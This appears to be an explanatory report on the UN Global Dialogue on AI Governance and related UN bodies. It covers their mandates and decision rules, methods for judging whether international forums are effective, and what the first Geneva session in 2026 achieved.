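# The effectiveness of UN-led forums on AI governance

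## What are the UN's AI forums, and what can they decide?

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting where governments, companies, researchers and civil-society groups discuss how to govern civilian artificial intelligence. AI governance covers the laws, standards and institutions that societies use to steer how AI systems are built and used. The Global Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and will meet again in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. A companion body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), has 40 experts who assess evidence but do not recommend policy.

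Every UN member state can attend the Global Dialogue, but it cannot pass laws, set technical standards or give orders to companies. Other parts of the UN were working on AI before the Global Dialogue existed, and a few have powers it lacks.

### From a warning to a standing forum

UN Secretary-General António Guterres raised AI before the General Assembly in September 2017, his first year in office. In September 2026, he said he had warned the Assembly in 2017 that AI could transform lives but also disrupt labour markets, global security and societies (Moyo, 2026, *UN chief warns about ‘killer robots’ amid AI debate*).

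A Secretary-General can issue warnings and convene meetings but cannot commit governments to anything. In October 2023, Guterres appointed 39 experts to a High-Level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, in September 2024, proposed measures including a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. On 22 September 2024, states adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact*, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to a longer declaration, the Pact for the Future. In the compact, they committed to establish the panel and initiate the dialogue, but left the design of both for later. For the fund, they only asked Guterres for financing options. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, still listed the three-billion-dollar fund as a proposal.

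The ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations on the design. On 26 August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted the result, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, better known as Resolution 79/325.

The formal launch followed in New York on 25 September 2025. In his speech, Guterres promised every country "a seat at the table of AI". He also said that the new forum would complement the work of the G7 and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), two groups of mostly rich countries. After months of consultations, delegations from 163 countries took part in the Geneva meeting, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, issued the Co-Chairs' Summary on 8 September 2026. In October the President of the General Assembly named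 the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea to chair the New York session.

### What each UN organ can decide

The General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and could not give it more power than the Assembly itself has. Each of the Assembly's 193 members has one vote. Under the UN Charter, the 1945 treaty that founded the organisation, the Assembly can decide the UN's own affairs, such as its budget, its appointments and the bodies it sets up, but it can only make recommendations to governments. The Secretary-General therefore had to open a call for candidates for the Scientific Panel when the Assembly told him to, but governments may ignore the Assembly's calls to cooperate over AI.

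The Security Council has only 15 members but much stronger powers, because all UN members have agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. If it finds a threat to peace, it can impose sanctions or authorise force. A substantive decision needs nine votes in favour, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it. Most of the companies that build the most capable AI systems are American or Chinese, so their home governments can block any Council rule they oppose.

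A specialised agency is a separate organisation with its own founding treaty, members and budget, linked to the UN by an agreement. The treaty determines what the agency can decide, and no agency has general authority over AI. Members of UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, can adopt conventions by a two-thirds majority and non-binding recommendations by a simple majority. Conventions bind only the states that ratify them. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) administers binding rules on the use of radio frequencies, but its technical standards are mostly voluntary. The World Health Organization has the strongest rule-making power of the three, because its assembly can adopt certain health regulations that bind every member that does not opt out in time.

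A binding instrument, usually a treaty, creates duties under international law for the states that join it. Governments negotiate and sign a text, then ratify it through their domestic procedures, and the treaty takes effect once enough of them have ratified it. States can adopt the text in the General Assembly, as they did in December 2024 with a convention on cybercrime. That convention needs forty ratifications to enter into force and creates no duties for states that stay out. A non-binding instrument, such as the Global Digital Compact, creates only political expectations. A government that disregards it breaks no law, though other governments can embarrass it by quoting its promise. Even a binding instrument does not guarantee compliance, which depends on whether the parties can check on each other and on the consequences of a breach.

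### Consensus and voting

The UN General Assembly adopted both *The Pact for the Future* (2024) and Resolution 79/325 without a vote, according to the official records. UN diplomats call this adoption by consensus. The presiding officer asks whether anyone objects, and the text passes if nobody does, so a state can let through a text it dislikes.

In the Assembly, however, consensus is only customary. Any member can ask for a vote, and then a majority decides (two-thirds on important questions, such as peace and security). The adoption of the Compact shows how this works. Negotiators had used a silence procedure, in which a draft counts as agreed unless a state objects by a deadline. More than ten states objected, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States*. On the day of adoption, Russia tabled an amendment to the Pact, with Iran,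 North Korea and Syria among its backers, as Global Issues' *Pact for the Future* (2024) recounts. The Assembly voted by 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, to take no action on the amendment, and adopted the whole package without a vote minutes later. Russia and its allies could delay the text and register their dissent, but they could not block its adoption.

Some UN forums decide by strict consensus, meaning that a decision passes only if no participating state objects, and there is no vote to fall back on. In such a forum, any one of the amendment's sponsors could have blocked the Pact. Whether a forum requires strict consensus affects what it can produce more than the number of participating states does.

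### The other UN venues for AI

Besides the Global Dialogue, AI comes up regularly in five places:

- **AI for Good**, a summit that the ITU holds in Geneva, is a showcase and meeting point for industry, engineers and officials, at which states take no decisions.
- **UNESCO** members adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in 2021, a non-binding text that governments later cited in the Global Digital Compact.
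- **The Human Rights Council**, 47 states that the General Assembly elects, passes non-binding resolutions on technology and rights and appoints independent experts to investigate abuses.
- **The Security Council** debates AI as a matter of peace and security, most recently on 24 November 2026.
- **The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)**, a treaty of 1980, is the framework in which states discuss autonomous weapons (weapons that select and engage targets without further human intervention), and they do so under the strict consensus rule.

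The Global Dialogue overlaps with some of these by design. Its joint secretariat includes the ITU, UNESCO, Guterres's office and the UN's Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (United Nations, 2026), and the Geneva session ran alongside AI for Good.

### What Resolution 79/325 allows

In paragraph 4 of the resolution the UN General Assembly set up the Global Dialogue as a platform to discuss international cooperation, share best practices and hold open discussions on AI governance. The stated aim is to help AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and to close digital divides between and within countries. Someone who comes to the text from the debate over dangerous AI may find this surprising. Safety is there, as one theme of seven. For the Geneva meeting the organisers sorted the seven themes into four clusters, as the United Nations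 set out beforehand:

| Cluster in Geneva | Themes from Resolution 79/325 |
|---|---|
| AI opportunities and implications | Social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications |
| Bridging AI divides | Gaps in capacity, including computing power and skills; open-source software, open data and open models |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Development of safe systems; compatibility of different governance approaches |
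| Human rights | Protection of human rights; transparency, accountability and human oversight |

All of this has to fit into at most two days a year, along with ministers' speeches and the presentation of the Scientific Panel's annual report, so each theme gets a few hours at best.

The Global Dialogue's regular output is the Co-Chairs' Summary, written by its two chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. States do not negotiate the summary, so it is quick to produce, but no government has agreed to it. For the second session, the Assembly also asked the chairs to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings would be the Dialogue's first product agreed by states. They would still be non-binding, and the Assembly made no provision for what happens if governments cannot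 agree, which could well happen. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) points out that the first chairs recorded continuing differences over the scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance.

Companies and civil-society groups attend the plenary, but the consultations on common understandings are for governments, and outside contributions are only "taken into account". Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* therefore describes non-governmental participation as more limited than states'.

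The Assembly also confined both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to the non-military domain, which may be their most damaging limit. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that Guterres told a Security Council debate in November 2026 that the line between civilian and military uses of technology is blurring. The same general-purpose model can summarise contracts for a law firm and intelligence reports for an army, but delegates to the Global Dialogue have a mandate to discuss only the civilian use.

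Funding is also limited. The secretariat has to work within existing UN resources, and travel support for delegates from poorer countries depends on voluntary donations.

Guterres hopes the forum will achieve more than its mandate allows. In the same debate, he said that states must use the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel to build cooperation, by which he meant common baselines for frontier AI (the most capable systems), common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and eventually a multilateral framework with independent oversight. Delegates in New York can discuss all of these, but governments would have to put them into effect through their own laws, a treaty, or a new body with powers the Global Dialogue lacks.

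### Whether the mandate runs past 2027

Resolution 79/325 sets no end date for the Global Dialogue. In paragraph 5, the General Assembly decided to convene it annually, alternating between Geneva and New York. In paragraph 6, it chose host events only for 2026 and 2027, but the word "initially" implies that later meetings would follow. However, the Center on International Cooperation, a research centre at New York University, writes of what the forum might become "beyond its current mandate", which suggests that the mandate has an end.

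Paragraph 12 leaves some doubt about whether the Global Dialogue would lapse unless the Assembly renewed it. Under it, the Assembly "may" consider and decide on the continuation of the terms of reference when it reviews the Global Digital Compact. "Continuation" suggests a renewal, but "may" does not require the Assembly to decide anything, and drafters who want a mandate to expire normally give it a date. The terms of the Scientific Panel's members also suggest that the mandates do not lapse at the review. Members serve for three years and could not have been appointed before August 2025, so their terms run at least to August 2028. Paragraph 12 covers both the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, so if both lapsed at a review in 2027, the Panel's members would lose their posts mid-term.

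The Global Dialogue probably has a standing mandate beyond 2027, which the Assembly can change or end at the review. If the Assembly decides nothing, the yearly meeting will still be mandated, but it will need a host event for 2028.

Governments agreed in the Compact to hold that review as a high-level meeting during the Assembly's eighty-second session. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* shows the eighty-first session running from September 2026 to September 2027, so the review cannot begin before September 2027. In December 2025 the Assembly referred to "the 2027 high-level meeting", according to IISD's *UNGA Adopts Outcome of High-level Meeting on WSIS+20*, which leaves September to December 2027. The Center on International Cooperation gives September, which is plausible because heads of government gather in New York that month, but neither the Compact nor Resolution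 79/325 sets a month.

The New York session in May 2027 is therefore the last one before governments can decide the forum's future, and its common understandings are meant to inform that decision. Much also depends on how broadly the two ambassadors who prepare the review define its scope. Schoemaker, who works at the UN's university, warns that a narrow review would only take stock of the Compact's paragraphs, while a broad one could assess all the separate arrangements for governing digital technology against a single set of expectations. Guterres will not take part as Secretary-General, because his successor takes office on 1 January 2027.

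## How can one tell whether an international forum works?

When governments review the Global Dialogue in 2027, it will have met twice. They will have attendance figures, one or two chairs' summaries and perhaps some common understandings, but they cannot tell from these whether anyone governs AI better because of the forum. Political scientists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly with environmental treaties, and their methods also apply to AI, though less well.

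### Output, outcome and impact

Researchers separate the results of an international organisation into output, outcome and impact. Output is what the organisation produces, such as texts, new bodies and pledges. Outcome is a change in how states and companies behave, and impact is a change in the underlying problem. Suppose governments at the Global Dialogue agreed that outside experts should test powerful AI models before release. The agreement would be an output. Developers letting the testers in would be an outcome, and fewer dangerous models reaching the public would be an impact. But developers might ignore the agreement, or comply with it while the testers miss important dangers.

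The political scientists Squatrito and Lundgren, who compare the performance of international organisations, prefer to judge them by output. This has some merit, because an organisation largely controls its own output, whereas outcome depends on governments and impact on many other things. But output is a poor basis for deciding whether a forum is worth having, because it can be very easy to produce. A chairs' summary needs no government's consent, and when a text needs every government's consent, drafters tend to remove whatever would oblige anyone to act.

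*What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* counts the ozone regime, meaning the rules and institutions that states built around ozone depletion, as a rare success because the problem no longer poses an imminent threat. It puts the climate and biodiversity regimes at the opposite end of the scale. Still, governments have met for climate talks almost every year since 1995 and have adopted both the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement.

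### The Oslo-Potsdam measure

A problem can shrink for reasons unrelated to the forum, so crediting the forum requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without it. Hovi, Sprinz and Underdal (2003), in *The Oslo-Potsdam Solution to Measuring Regime Effectiveness*, defend a formula that includes this counterfactual. It uses three numbers on the same scale: the actual outcome, the outcome with no regime, and the "collective optimum", the best outcome the states could have reached together.

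effectiveness = (actual performance − no-regime performance) / (collective optimum − no-regime performance)

The score is the improvement that the regime brought about divided by the improvement that was possible. A regime that changed nothing scores 0, and one that achieved everything it could scores 1.

In a hypothetical case, the scale is the percentage of powerful new AI models that outside experts test before release. Experts test 35 per cent of these models with the forum in place and would have tested 20 per cent without it. The optimum is 80 per cent, because for some models a test costs more than it is worth. The forum has added 15 percentage points out of a possible 60, so its effectiveness is 15/60, or 0.25.

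Someone could go out and count the 35. The 20 is a guess, since nobody can observe the world without the forum. The table keeps the actual figure at 35 and the optimum at 80, and changes only the guess:

| Guess for no forum | Improvement credited to the forum | Improvement possible | Effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 70 | 0.36 |
| 20 | 15 | 60 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 5 | 50 | 0.10 |
| 35 | 0 | 45 | 0 |
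| 40 | −5 | 40 | −0.13 |

Changing the guess about what would have happened without the forum by ten points either way lets an analyst report any score from 0.10 to 0.36 from the same facts. A guess of 40 would imply that the forum did harm, which is possible, since companies might have put off accepting tests while they waited for a UN text.

Mistakes about the optimum matter less here than mistakes about the counterfactual. From the starting values, raising the counterfactual by one point lowers the score by about 0.0125, while raising the optimum by one point lowers it by about 0.004, a third as much. The ratio between the two effects is (optimum − actual) / (actual − no regime), so it grows as the forum's contribution shrinks. A wrong counterfactual therefore distorts the score most for a young forum with small effects.

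Oran Young, a leading scholar of environmental regimes, objected that experts cannot estimate the counterfactual reliably and that people will disagree about the optimum. He added that the formula leaves out learning and side effects, so a regime that does more harm than good could still score well. Hovi and colleagues concede a fair amount of this. Their best reply is that an imprecise guess can still show the direction of change if the error stays about the same from one period to the next. In *Determining Regime Effectiveness* (2003), Young saw conceptual merit in the approach but held that it had still not solved the problems with the counterfactual and the optimum.

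### Why the guess is harder for AI

*Measuring the Effectiveness of International Environmental Regimes* (Helm and Sprinz, 1999) applied the formula to two treaties on air pollution in Europe and found positive effects. Experts could estimate, in tonnes, what a country would have emitted without the treaty, but AI governance has no comparable unit. A delegate who mainly fears losing control of AI systems and one who mainly fears that poor countries will go without them would not choose the same scale, let alone the same optimum.

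The usual ways of estimating the counterfactual also work badly. Comparing the present with the situation before the regime began is unreliable because AI changes so fast for other reasons. Even for environmental regimes, Grundig (2012) argued in *Dealing with the temporal domain of regime effectiveness* that the measure does not deal adequately with time. Comparing members with non-members is difficult because most countries sent delegations to Geneva, and those that stayed away are not a random sample. And a company that starts to admit outside testers after a UN meeting may be responding to a European law, a large customer or an accident.

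Evidence that a forum recommends good measures does not show that the forum itself works. *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* explains that many tobacco control policies work at the national level, but that this leaves open whether governments needed a treaty to adopt them. Similarly, proof that pre-release tests make AI safer would not show that the Global Dialogue makes AI safer.

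Nobody should publish an effectiveness score for the Global Dialogue. The formula is still useful because anyone who uses it to credit the forum with an improvement has to say what they think would have happened without the forum, preferably as a range.

### What the record of treaties suggests

Treaties are easier to study than discussion forums because there are many of them and they have signature dates and member lists. In 2022, Steven Hoffman and colleagues published a systematic review of treaties' effects in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The team searched 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations, Hoffman says in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Only about 82 gave enough detail for the team to pool their results, and the analysis covered 53 treaties, co-author Mathieu Poirier says in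 Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. For treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security, the researchers found no significant effect in the intended direction. Some results were the opposite of those intended. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman cite the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with more child labour. They suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic reward and face few consequences when they break them.

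Trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Among other treaties, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was the only design feature the team examined that was associated with better results. Provisions for complaints, oversight and transparency were not. This raises doubts about Guterres's proposed framework for AI, which would rest on independent oversight. Treaties that states negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD had measurable effects, while those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also seemed to weaken as more countries took part in the negotiations.

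There are good reasons not to lean too hard on these results:

- Failing to find an effect is different from finding that there is none. Poirier and Hoffman themselves write that many of the treaties "have either not worked or have been insufficiently studied".
- An average over a whole field can hide a success like the ozone regime.
- To pool outcomes as different as child labour and pollution, the team converted them into Z-statistics, which show how clearly an effect stands out from chance. They do not show how much good it did.
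- Governments choose which treaties to join and when to accept enforcement. They may accept it mostly where they already intend to comply, in which case adding sanctions to some other treaty would achieve less than the comparison suggests. The venue finding has a similar weakness, since economic organisations mostly handle economic treaties.

For a forum without rules, the most important result is that treaties' effects were largest when researchers measured them from signing, much smaller when measured from ratification, and absent when measured from entry into force. Poirier infers that the negotiations, with their press attention and contacts between officials, may do more than the law that follows. Similarly, *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements lessons from 20 years of INEA* (Kalfagianni and Young, 2022), a review of 147 articles, lists among the conditions for success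 a set of tools that is not limited to rules.

If that is right, discussion alone could be useful. But governments may also sign a treaty because they have already decided to change, in which case the signature doesn't explain the change. These negotiations also all led to a treaty, and officials who expect to sign a binding text have reasons to prepare at home that officials attending a two-day discussion do not.

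### The Internet Governance Forum

The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a better test because it has never had rules to rely on. Since 2006 it has brought governments, companies, engineers and civil-society groups together once a year to discuss how to run the internet. It has no policy-making power (Internet Governance Project, 2025). In December 2025 the General Assembly made it a permanent UN forum.

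The output of the Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is easy to find. The IGF counts 174 national, regional and youth versions of itself in its network. The most concrete claim about outcomes concerns internet exchange points in Africa, facilities where local networks hand traffic directly to each other. According to the DNS Research Federation, Africa had barely 12 of them in 2007 and 53 in 2023. The federation calls the IGF "a key driver" of this growth because it helped build demand, develop regulations and raise funds.

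The exchange points are real, but their link to the IGF is much less certain. The DNS Research Federation relied on nearly 50 interviews with IGF participants and a text analysis of over 1,000 IGF documents. People who keep going to a forum probably think well of it, and the forum's own documents are a poor guide to what would have happened without it. There is also at least one other possible explanation, since *A Vibrant Community Works to Make the Internet Better in Africa* describes an annual African forum on exchange points that the Internet Society, a non-profit organisation that promotes internet access, launched in 2010. The Internet Governance Project, which wanted to end the wider UN process on the information society, attributes ninety per cent or more of digital development to commercial, social and private efforts, but does not show how it arrived at the figure. In the formula,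 actual performance is 53, but nobody has a good estimate of the no-forum number, which could be, for example, 20 or 53.

Supporters also cite the 2016 handover, in which the United States gave up its oversight of the internet's central directory of names and addresses. Internet Society's *Internet Governance Forum (IGF)* credits discussions at the 2014 and 2015 meetings with raising awareness and building trust in the model that guided the handover. That is plausible, but the discussions cannot have prompted the decision, because the United States had announced its intention in March 2014, before either meeting. At most, they made the handover easier to design and accept.

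*Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum (2025)*, a sympathetic account, admits that the forum's impact is "difficult to trace", because others carry out the solutions elsewhere. This is surely true of any discussion forum, but supporters of a forum with no impact could conveniently say the same.

Researchers can also ask people more directly whether an agreement changed policy. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice* reports interviews with informants in four high-income countries about a voluntary code on the recruitment of foreign health workers. Eleven months after the code's adoption, and again after four years, most informants reported no significant policy changes in their countries as a direct result of it. Interviews are limited evidence, but these at least allowed for an unfavourable answer.

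### The UN cyber norms

The UN talks on cybersecurity went further than the IGF because states agreed on how they should behave. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) traces the talks to a General Assembly resolution of the late 1990s. A series of expert groups followed. In 2010 one group noted that states lacked a shared understanding of the norms in this area, and in 2015 another agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the Assembly welcomed without a vote. Under these norms, for example, states should respond to requests for help and should not intentionally damage each other's critical infrastructure or harm the teams that respond to cyber emergencies.

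This output is impressive, if slow. The G7, the G20 and two regional organisations in Europe and Southeast Asia later endorsed the norms, according to Global Partners Digital (2019). Kastelic finds no record of a state explicitly opposing them. But between 2021 and 2025 governments argued at length over whether to implement the existing norms or write new ones, and in 2026 the argument moved to a permanent body, the Global Mechanism.

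The best evidence on outcomes comes from *A UN Effect?* (Pawlak, 2026), a study of the European Union. It identifies 55 EU activities that fit the 11 UN norms, from incident-reporting duties to a network of emergency response teams. Pawlak is careful not to conclude that the norms caused these activities, since many of them reflect the EU's internal priorities and EU institutions rarely mention the norms in connection with them. Influence can also run the other way, when states that help write a norm base it on what they already do.

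Pawlak offers a second reading, in which officials have absorbed the norms so deeply that they no longer need to cite them. This may be correct for some measures. But officials who had never heard of the norms would not cite them either, so the lack of citations is not evidence for this reading.

Explicit links are rarer. The UK government has published a paper on the practical steps it took to implement the norms, and Pawlak names Australia, Canada, Russia and South Korea among the few others to have connected domestic measures to specific norms. Some of this may be relabelling of existing measures. The EU's responses to cyberattacks are better evidence of the forum's influence. EU governments have issued joint statements in support of countries such as Georgia and Ukraine, and many EU statements of this kind refer explicitly to the UN framework. This change in conduct is modest but clearly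 tied to the forum, because officials are using a UN text to explain what another state did wrong, which they could not have done before the text existed.

It is unclear whether states now attack each other less. Pawlak finds that the EU has put the positive duties into practice more readily than the prohibitions, partly because national security remains with the member states. Restraint is also harder to observe, since nobody can count the attacks that a government considered and decided against. The evidence is therefore weakest on the most important promise, which is not to attack, and the norms include no verification that could provide better evidence.

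### Four questions for a UN AI forum

A forum as young as the Global Dialogue will not have had time for much impact, and its output is weak evidence of whether it works. It makes more sense to look for the steps by which talk could change conduct. Four questions cover these steps, and each can be asked of any UN forum on AI. A "yes" to any of them counts for less if governments would have taken the same step without the forum.

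- **Does it inform?** Governments should learn something they did not know and then use it. Good evidence would be a law, a budget or a negotiating position that draws on the forum's findings, above all in a country with few experts of its own. Attendance and downloads are not enough.
- **Does it align?** Countries or companies that used different definitions, tests or standards should move closer together. The order of events matters here, because a text that merely describes what its authors already had in common has aligned nobody. It helps if drafts or officials' own accounts show that they worked from the forum's text.
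- **Does it commit?** Named states or companies should promise something specific enough that others can tell when they break it. A non-binding promise can count, as the cyber norms do, but a promise that requires no change from anyone should not.
- **Does it check?** Someone other than the party that made the promise should find out whether it has kept it, and a breach should cost it something. Neither the IGF nor the cyber norms have such a procedure. If Hoffman and colleagues are right about enforcement, reports and reviews will probably not be enough without the cost.

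## What did the first Global Dialogue achieve?

The people who ran the Geneva meeting set very different standards for it. Egriselda López of El Salvador, one of the two chairs, described a process that should produce tangible outcomes, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. Her co-chair, Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, asked for less in his opening remarks, transcribed in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. He hoped that delegates would understand their differences better, identify areas of convergence and collect best practices. Guterres asked for much more. He wanted people to be able to say by the New York session in May 2027, ten months later, that the work begun in Geneva "is making AI safer, fairer, more accessible and more ethical".

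The first Global Dialogue met Tammsaar's standard. By López's standard, it achieved something modest, a coalition on children's rights that has since attracted some funding. Nobody can yet show that the meeting has affected AI itself.

### Six months of consultations

From January 2026 the organisers held consultations online, by region and by theme, and invited written submissions. They received more than 1,500 submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Aneja and Gupta (2026) point out in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that more than half came from Asia and Africa, and that civil-society groups sent more than any other kind of participant. The organisers also asked how the forum should work, which existing initiatives it should build on and what it could add to them. Aneja and Gupta, who work at the Indian research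 studio Digital Futures Lab, criticise much else about the forum but commend the organisers for not taking its value for granted.

More than five hundred submissions called for the process to continue after July. The ITU presents this as an area of consensus, but these were only about a third of all submissions. The rest may not have addressed the question, but people who write to a forum are likely to want it to continue.

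The best-known finding from the consultations is that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries to acquire the skills, data, computing power and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. This split is probably less sharp than it sounds. The submission form that the OECD (2026) completed let respondents select up to four themes as priorities for action "by your entity". If the organisers ranked the themes by counting selections, many governments may have ticked both capacity-building and safety. Because the wording also invited respondents to describe their own work, a ministry in a country with few data centres and a research group that tests AI models could tick different boxes even if they agreed about what the world needs most.

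### Who came to Geneva

Reported attendance varies. When the chairs released their summary, CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reported more than 3,000 participants, delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, reports more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. Tammsaar welcomed "nearly 4,000" at the opening. The higher figures may include people who registered but did not attend.

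All 193 UN member states could have attended, but by either count of countries, more than twenty sent no delegation. Guterres nevertheless told the opening session that 193 nations were stepping through the door together, and Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) also write in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that all 193 took part.

The United States took part at a low level. Tanner and colleagues report that Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke in Geneva about AI adoption, economic growth and liberty, although Aneja and Gupta describe the United States as absent.

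Over the two days, delegates heard the Scientific Panel present its preliminary report and held a plenary discussion on each of the four themes. Ministers and other groups also met in another plenary, which the organisers called a "Dialogue of Dialogues".

### The four areas of convergence

López and Tammsaar's 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary lists four areas of "emerging convergence", which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The table shows the most definite point in each area and what a government would still need to know to act on it.

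| Area | Most definite point | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Promise and risks of AI | Countries need capacity, not access alone | How to weigh opportunities against risks |
| Divides between countries | Sustained investment is essential | Who pays, how much and by when |
| Human rights | Children need particular protection | What states and companies must do |
| International cooperation | The UN offers a distinctive platform | Which rules should become compatible, and how |

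None of the four is specific enough for anyone to breach. The second comes closest to a programme, because the chairs list what poorer countries lack, including connectivity, computing power, data, skills and institutions. But a government can agree that investment in these is essential without spending anything on them.

The chairs wrote that protecting human rights "must be considered throughout the AI life cycle". This is weaker than existing law, which requires states that have ratified human rights treaties to respect those rights, not just consider protecting them. The fourth area is partly circular, because one of the points on which the chairs saw participants converge is the need to "identify areas of possible convergence".

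The fourth area is also the only one that a major government has since openly resisted. In September, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that international talks on AI must not turn into global governance, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

States did not negotiate the Summary, so a need for consensus does not explain why the four areas are vague. The chairs may have heard participants agree on nothing more specific, or they may not have wanted to put governments off before the harder talks in New York.

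They certainly had more specific proposals to choose from. On 31 July, five weeks before the Summary came out, five civil-society coalitions published Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). They asked the chairs to:

- make a precautionary approach the baseline for developing and deploying AI
- acknowledge that international law already applies to how companies design, sell and deploy AI
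- name uses that call for a ban or a moratorium, such as biometric mass surveillance and harmful social scoring.

None of these requests appears among the four areas of convergence.

### Where governments differed

Human rights is the least convincing of the four areas of convergence. An EJIL: Talk! article found that the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that includes about two-thirds of UN members, did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom in its statement. Neither did Türkiye, Japan or a group of states that promotes capacity-building. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all wanted AI to be grounded in international human rights law. The article concludes that jurisdictions disagree about the need for a rights-based approach.

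That may be right, but silence in a short statement is weak evidence of opposition. Japan does not oppose human rights law. Uruguay, a member of the Group of 77, said on its own what the bloc left out. A bloc of that size tends to speak about what its members have in common, which here is a need for money, skills and technology. The omission still matters for the New York session, where governments are supposed to agree on common understandings and will struggle to do so without this bloc. If the bloc treats human rights as optional, governments may drop the third area first.

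The article is more hopeful about universal access to AI and the capacity to govern it. This theme came up repeatedly in the statements, fits the UN's development work and, according to the article, could lead to some commitments. Aneja and Gupta think the UN wrongly assumes that more access to AI is desirable in itself, and so avoids asking who profits from the spread of "a brittle and risky technology", or whether AI helps development projects at all. They see the same assumption in the order of the themes, which puts opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights.

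Their objection is strongest against programmes that only hand out tools, and much weaker against help with oversight, which Aneja herself argued for in Geneva. "One of the least-discussed AI divides is the lack of oversight capacity," she said, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. The discussion of AI divides also covered developing countries' need for help with evaluating AI systems, setting standards for public purchases and reporting incidents. Helping a regulator test models before hospitals buy them improves both capacity and safety. Help with oversight is therefore a good candidate for a project on which the rankings of governments and civil-society groups do not conflict.

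### Guterres's four initiatives

In his opening speech, Guterres warned that institutions "were built to govern machines that follow commands" and promoted four initiatives (United Nations, *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*).

| Initiative | What Guterres asked for | Known response |
|---|---|---|
| AI Child Safety Pledge | Companies test systems that children can reach, under independent oversight; prevent sexual images of children; connect children in distress to human help | No company appears to have signed it |
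| Global Fund for AI | Governments back a fund for skills, data and affordable computing power | Guterres said in July that he would shortly send the General Assembly his recommendations |
| Capacity-building network | States nominate centres that share knowledge and training | More than 20 states had nominated centres by July |
| AI Environmental Transparency Initiative | Major AI companies publish their carbon, water and land footprint and power all data centres with renewable energy by 2030 | "A few companies" had taken first steps by July, according to Guterres |

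Before the Geneva meeting opened, governments had already nominated centres and some companies had taken steps on the environment. Guterres had launched the environmental initiative two weeks earlier. At most, the Global Dialogue publicised these two efforts.

The fund addresses what the Group of 77 cares about most, but it depends on others to finance it. Guterres said private investment in AI infrastructure approached half a trillion dollars in 2025, and that public investment in AI capacity for developing countries was "a rounding error" by comparison. The $3 billion fund his advisers proposed in 2024 would equal about 0.6 per cent of that private investment. That would be a lot of money for training regulators but very little for building data centres.

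The pledge is the most specific of the four. Anyone could ask a company which child-safety tests it ran and who oversaw them, but the Co-Chairs' Summary can't be checked this way. The pledge's strictness may also put companies off. Its third rule requires a system to stop and connect a child to human support when the child shows signs of distress, so a company that signed would have to decide what counts as distress and arrange for people to provide that support.

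### The children's coalition

Work on child safety continued after the meeting. A Coalition for Children's Rights and Protection in the Age of Artificial Intelligence began its work at the Global Dialogue. Its members are governments, UN agencies, technology companies and civil-society groups. Seventeen countries had joined by 7 July, including Brazil, Canada, France and both chairs' countries, according to Global Issues' *New coalition puts children’s rights at the centre of the AI age* (2026). UN News (2026) reports that members promised to include children's views in the design, rollout and oversight of AI systems, and to treat this as a legal obligation under children's right to be heard.

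In November, OpenAI committed two million dollars to the coalition's scientific research network. The money will help researchers develop tools to measure AI's risks and opportunities for children, according to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children's safety*. At the Paris Peace Forum, OpenAI also signed a Charter of Engagement for Safer AI for Children, which is a different text from Guterres's pledge. Of everything that followed the Geneva meeting, the funding is the easiest to trace back to it, because the coalition started there.

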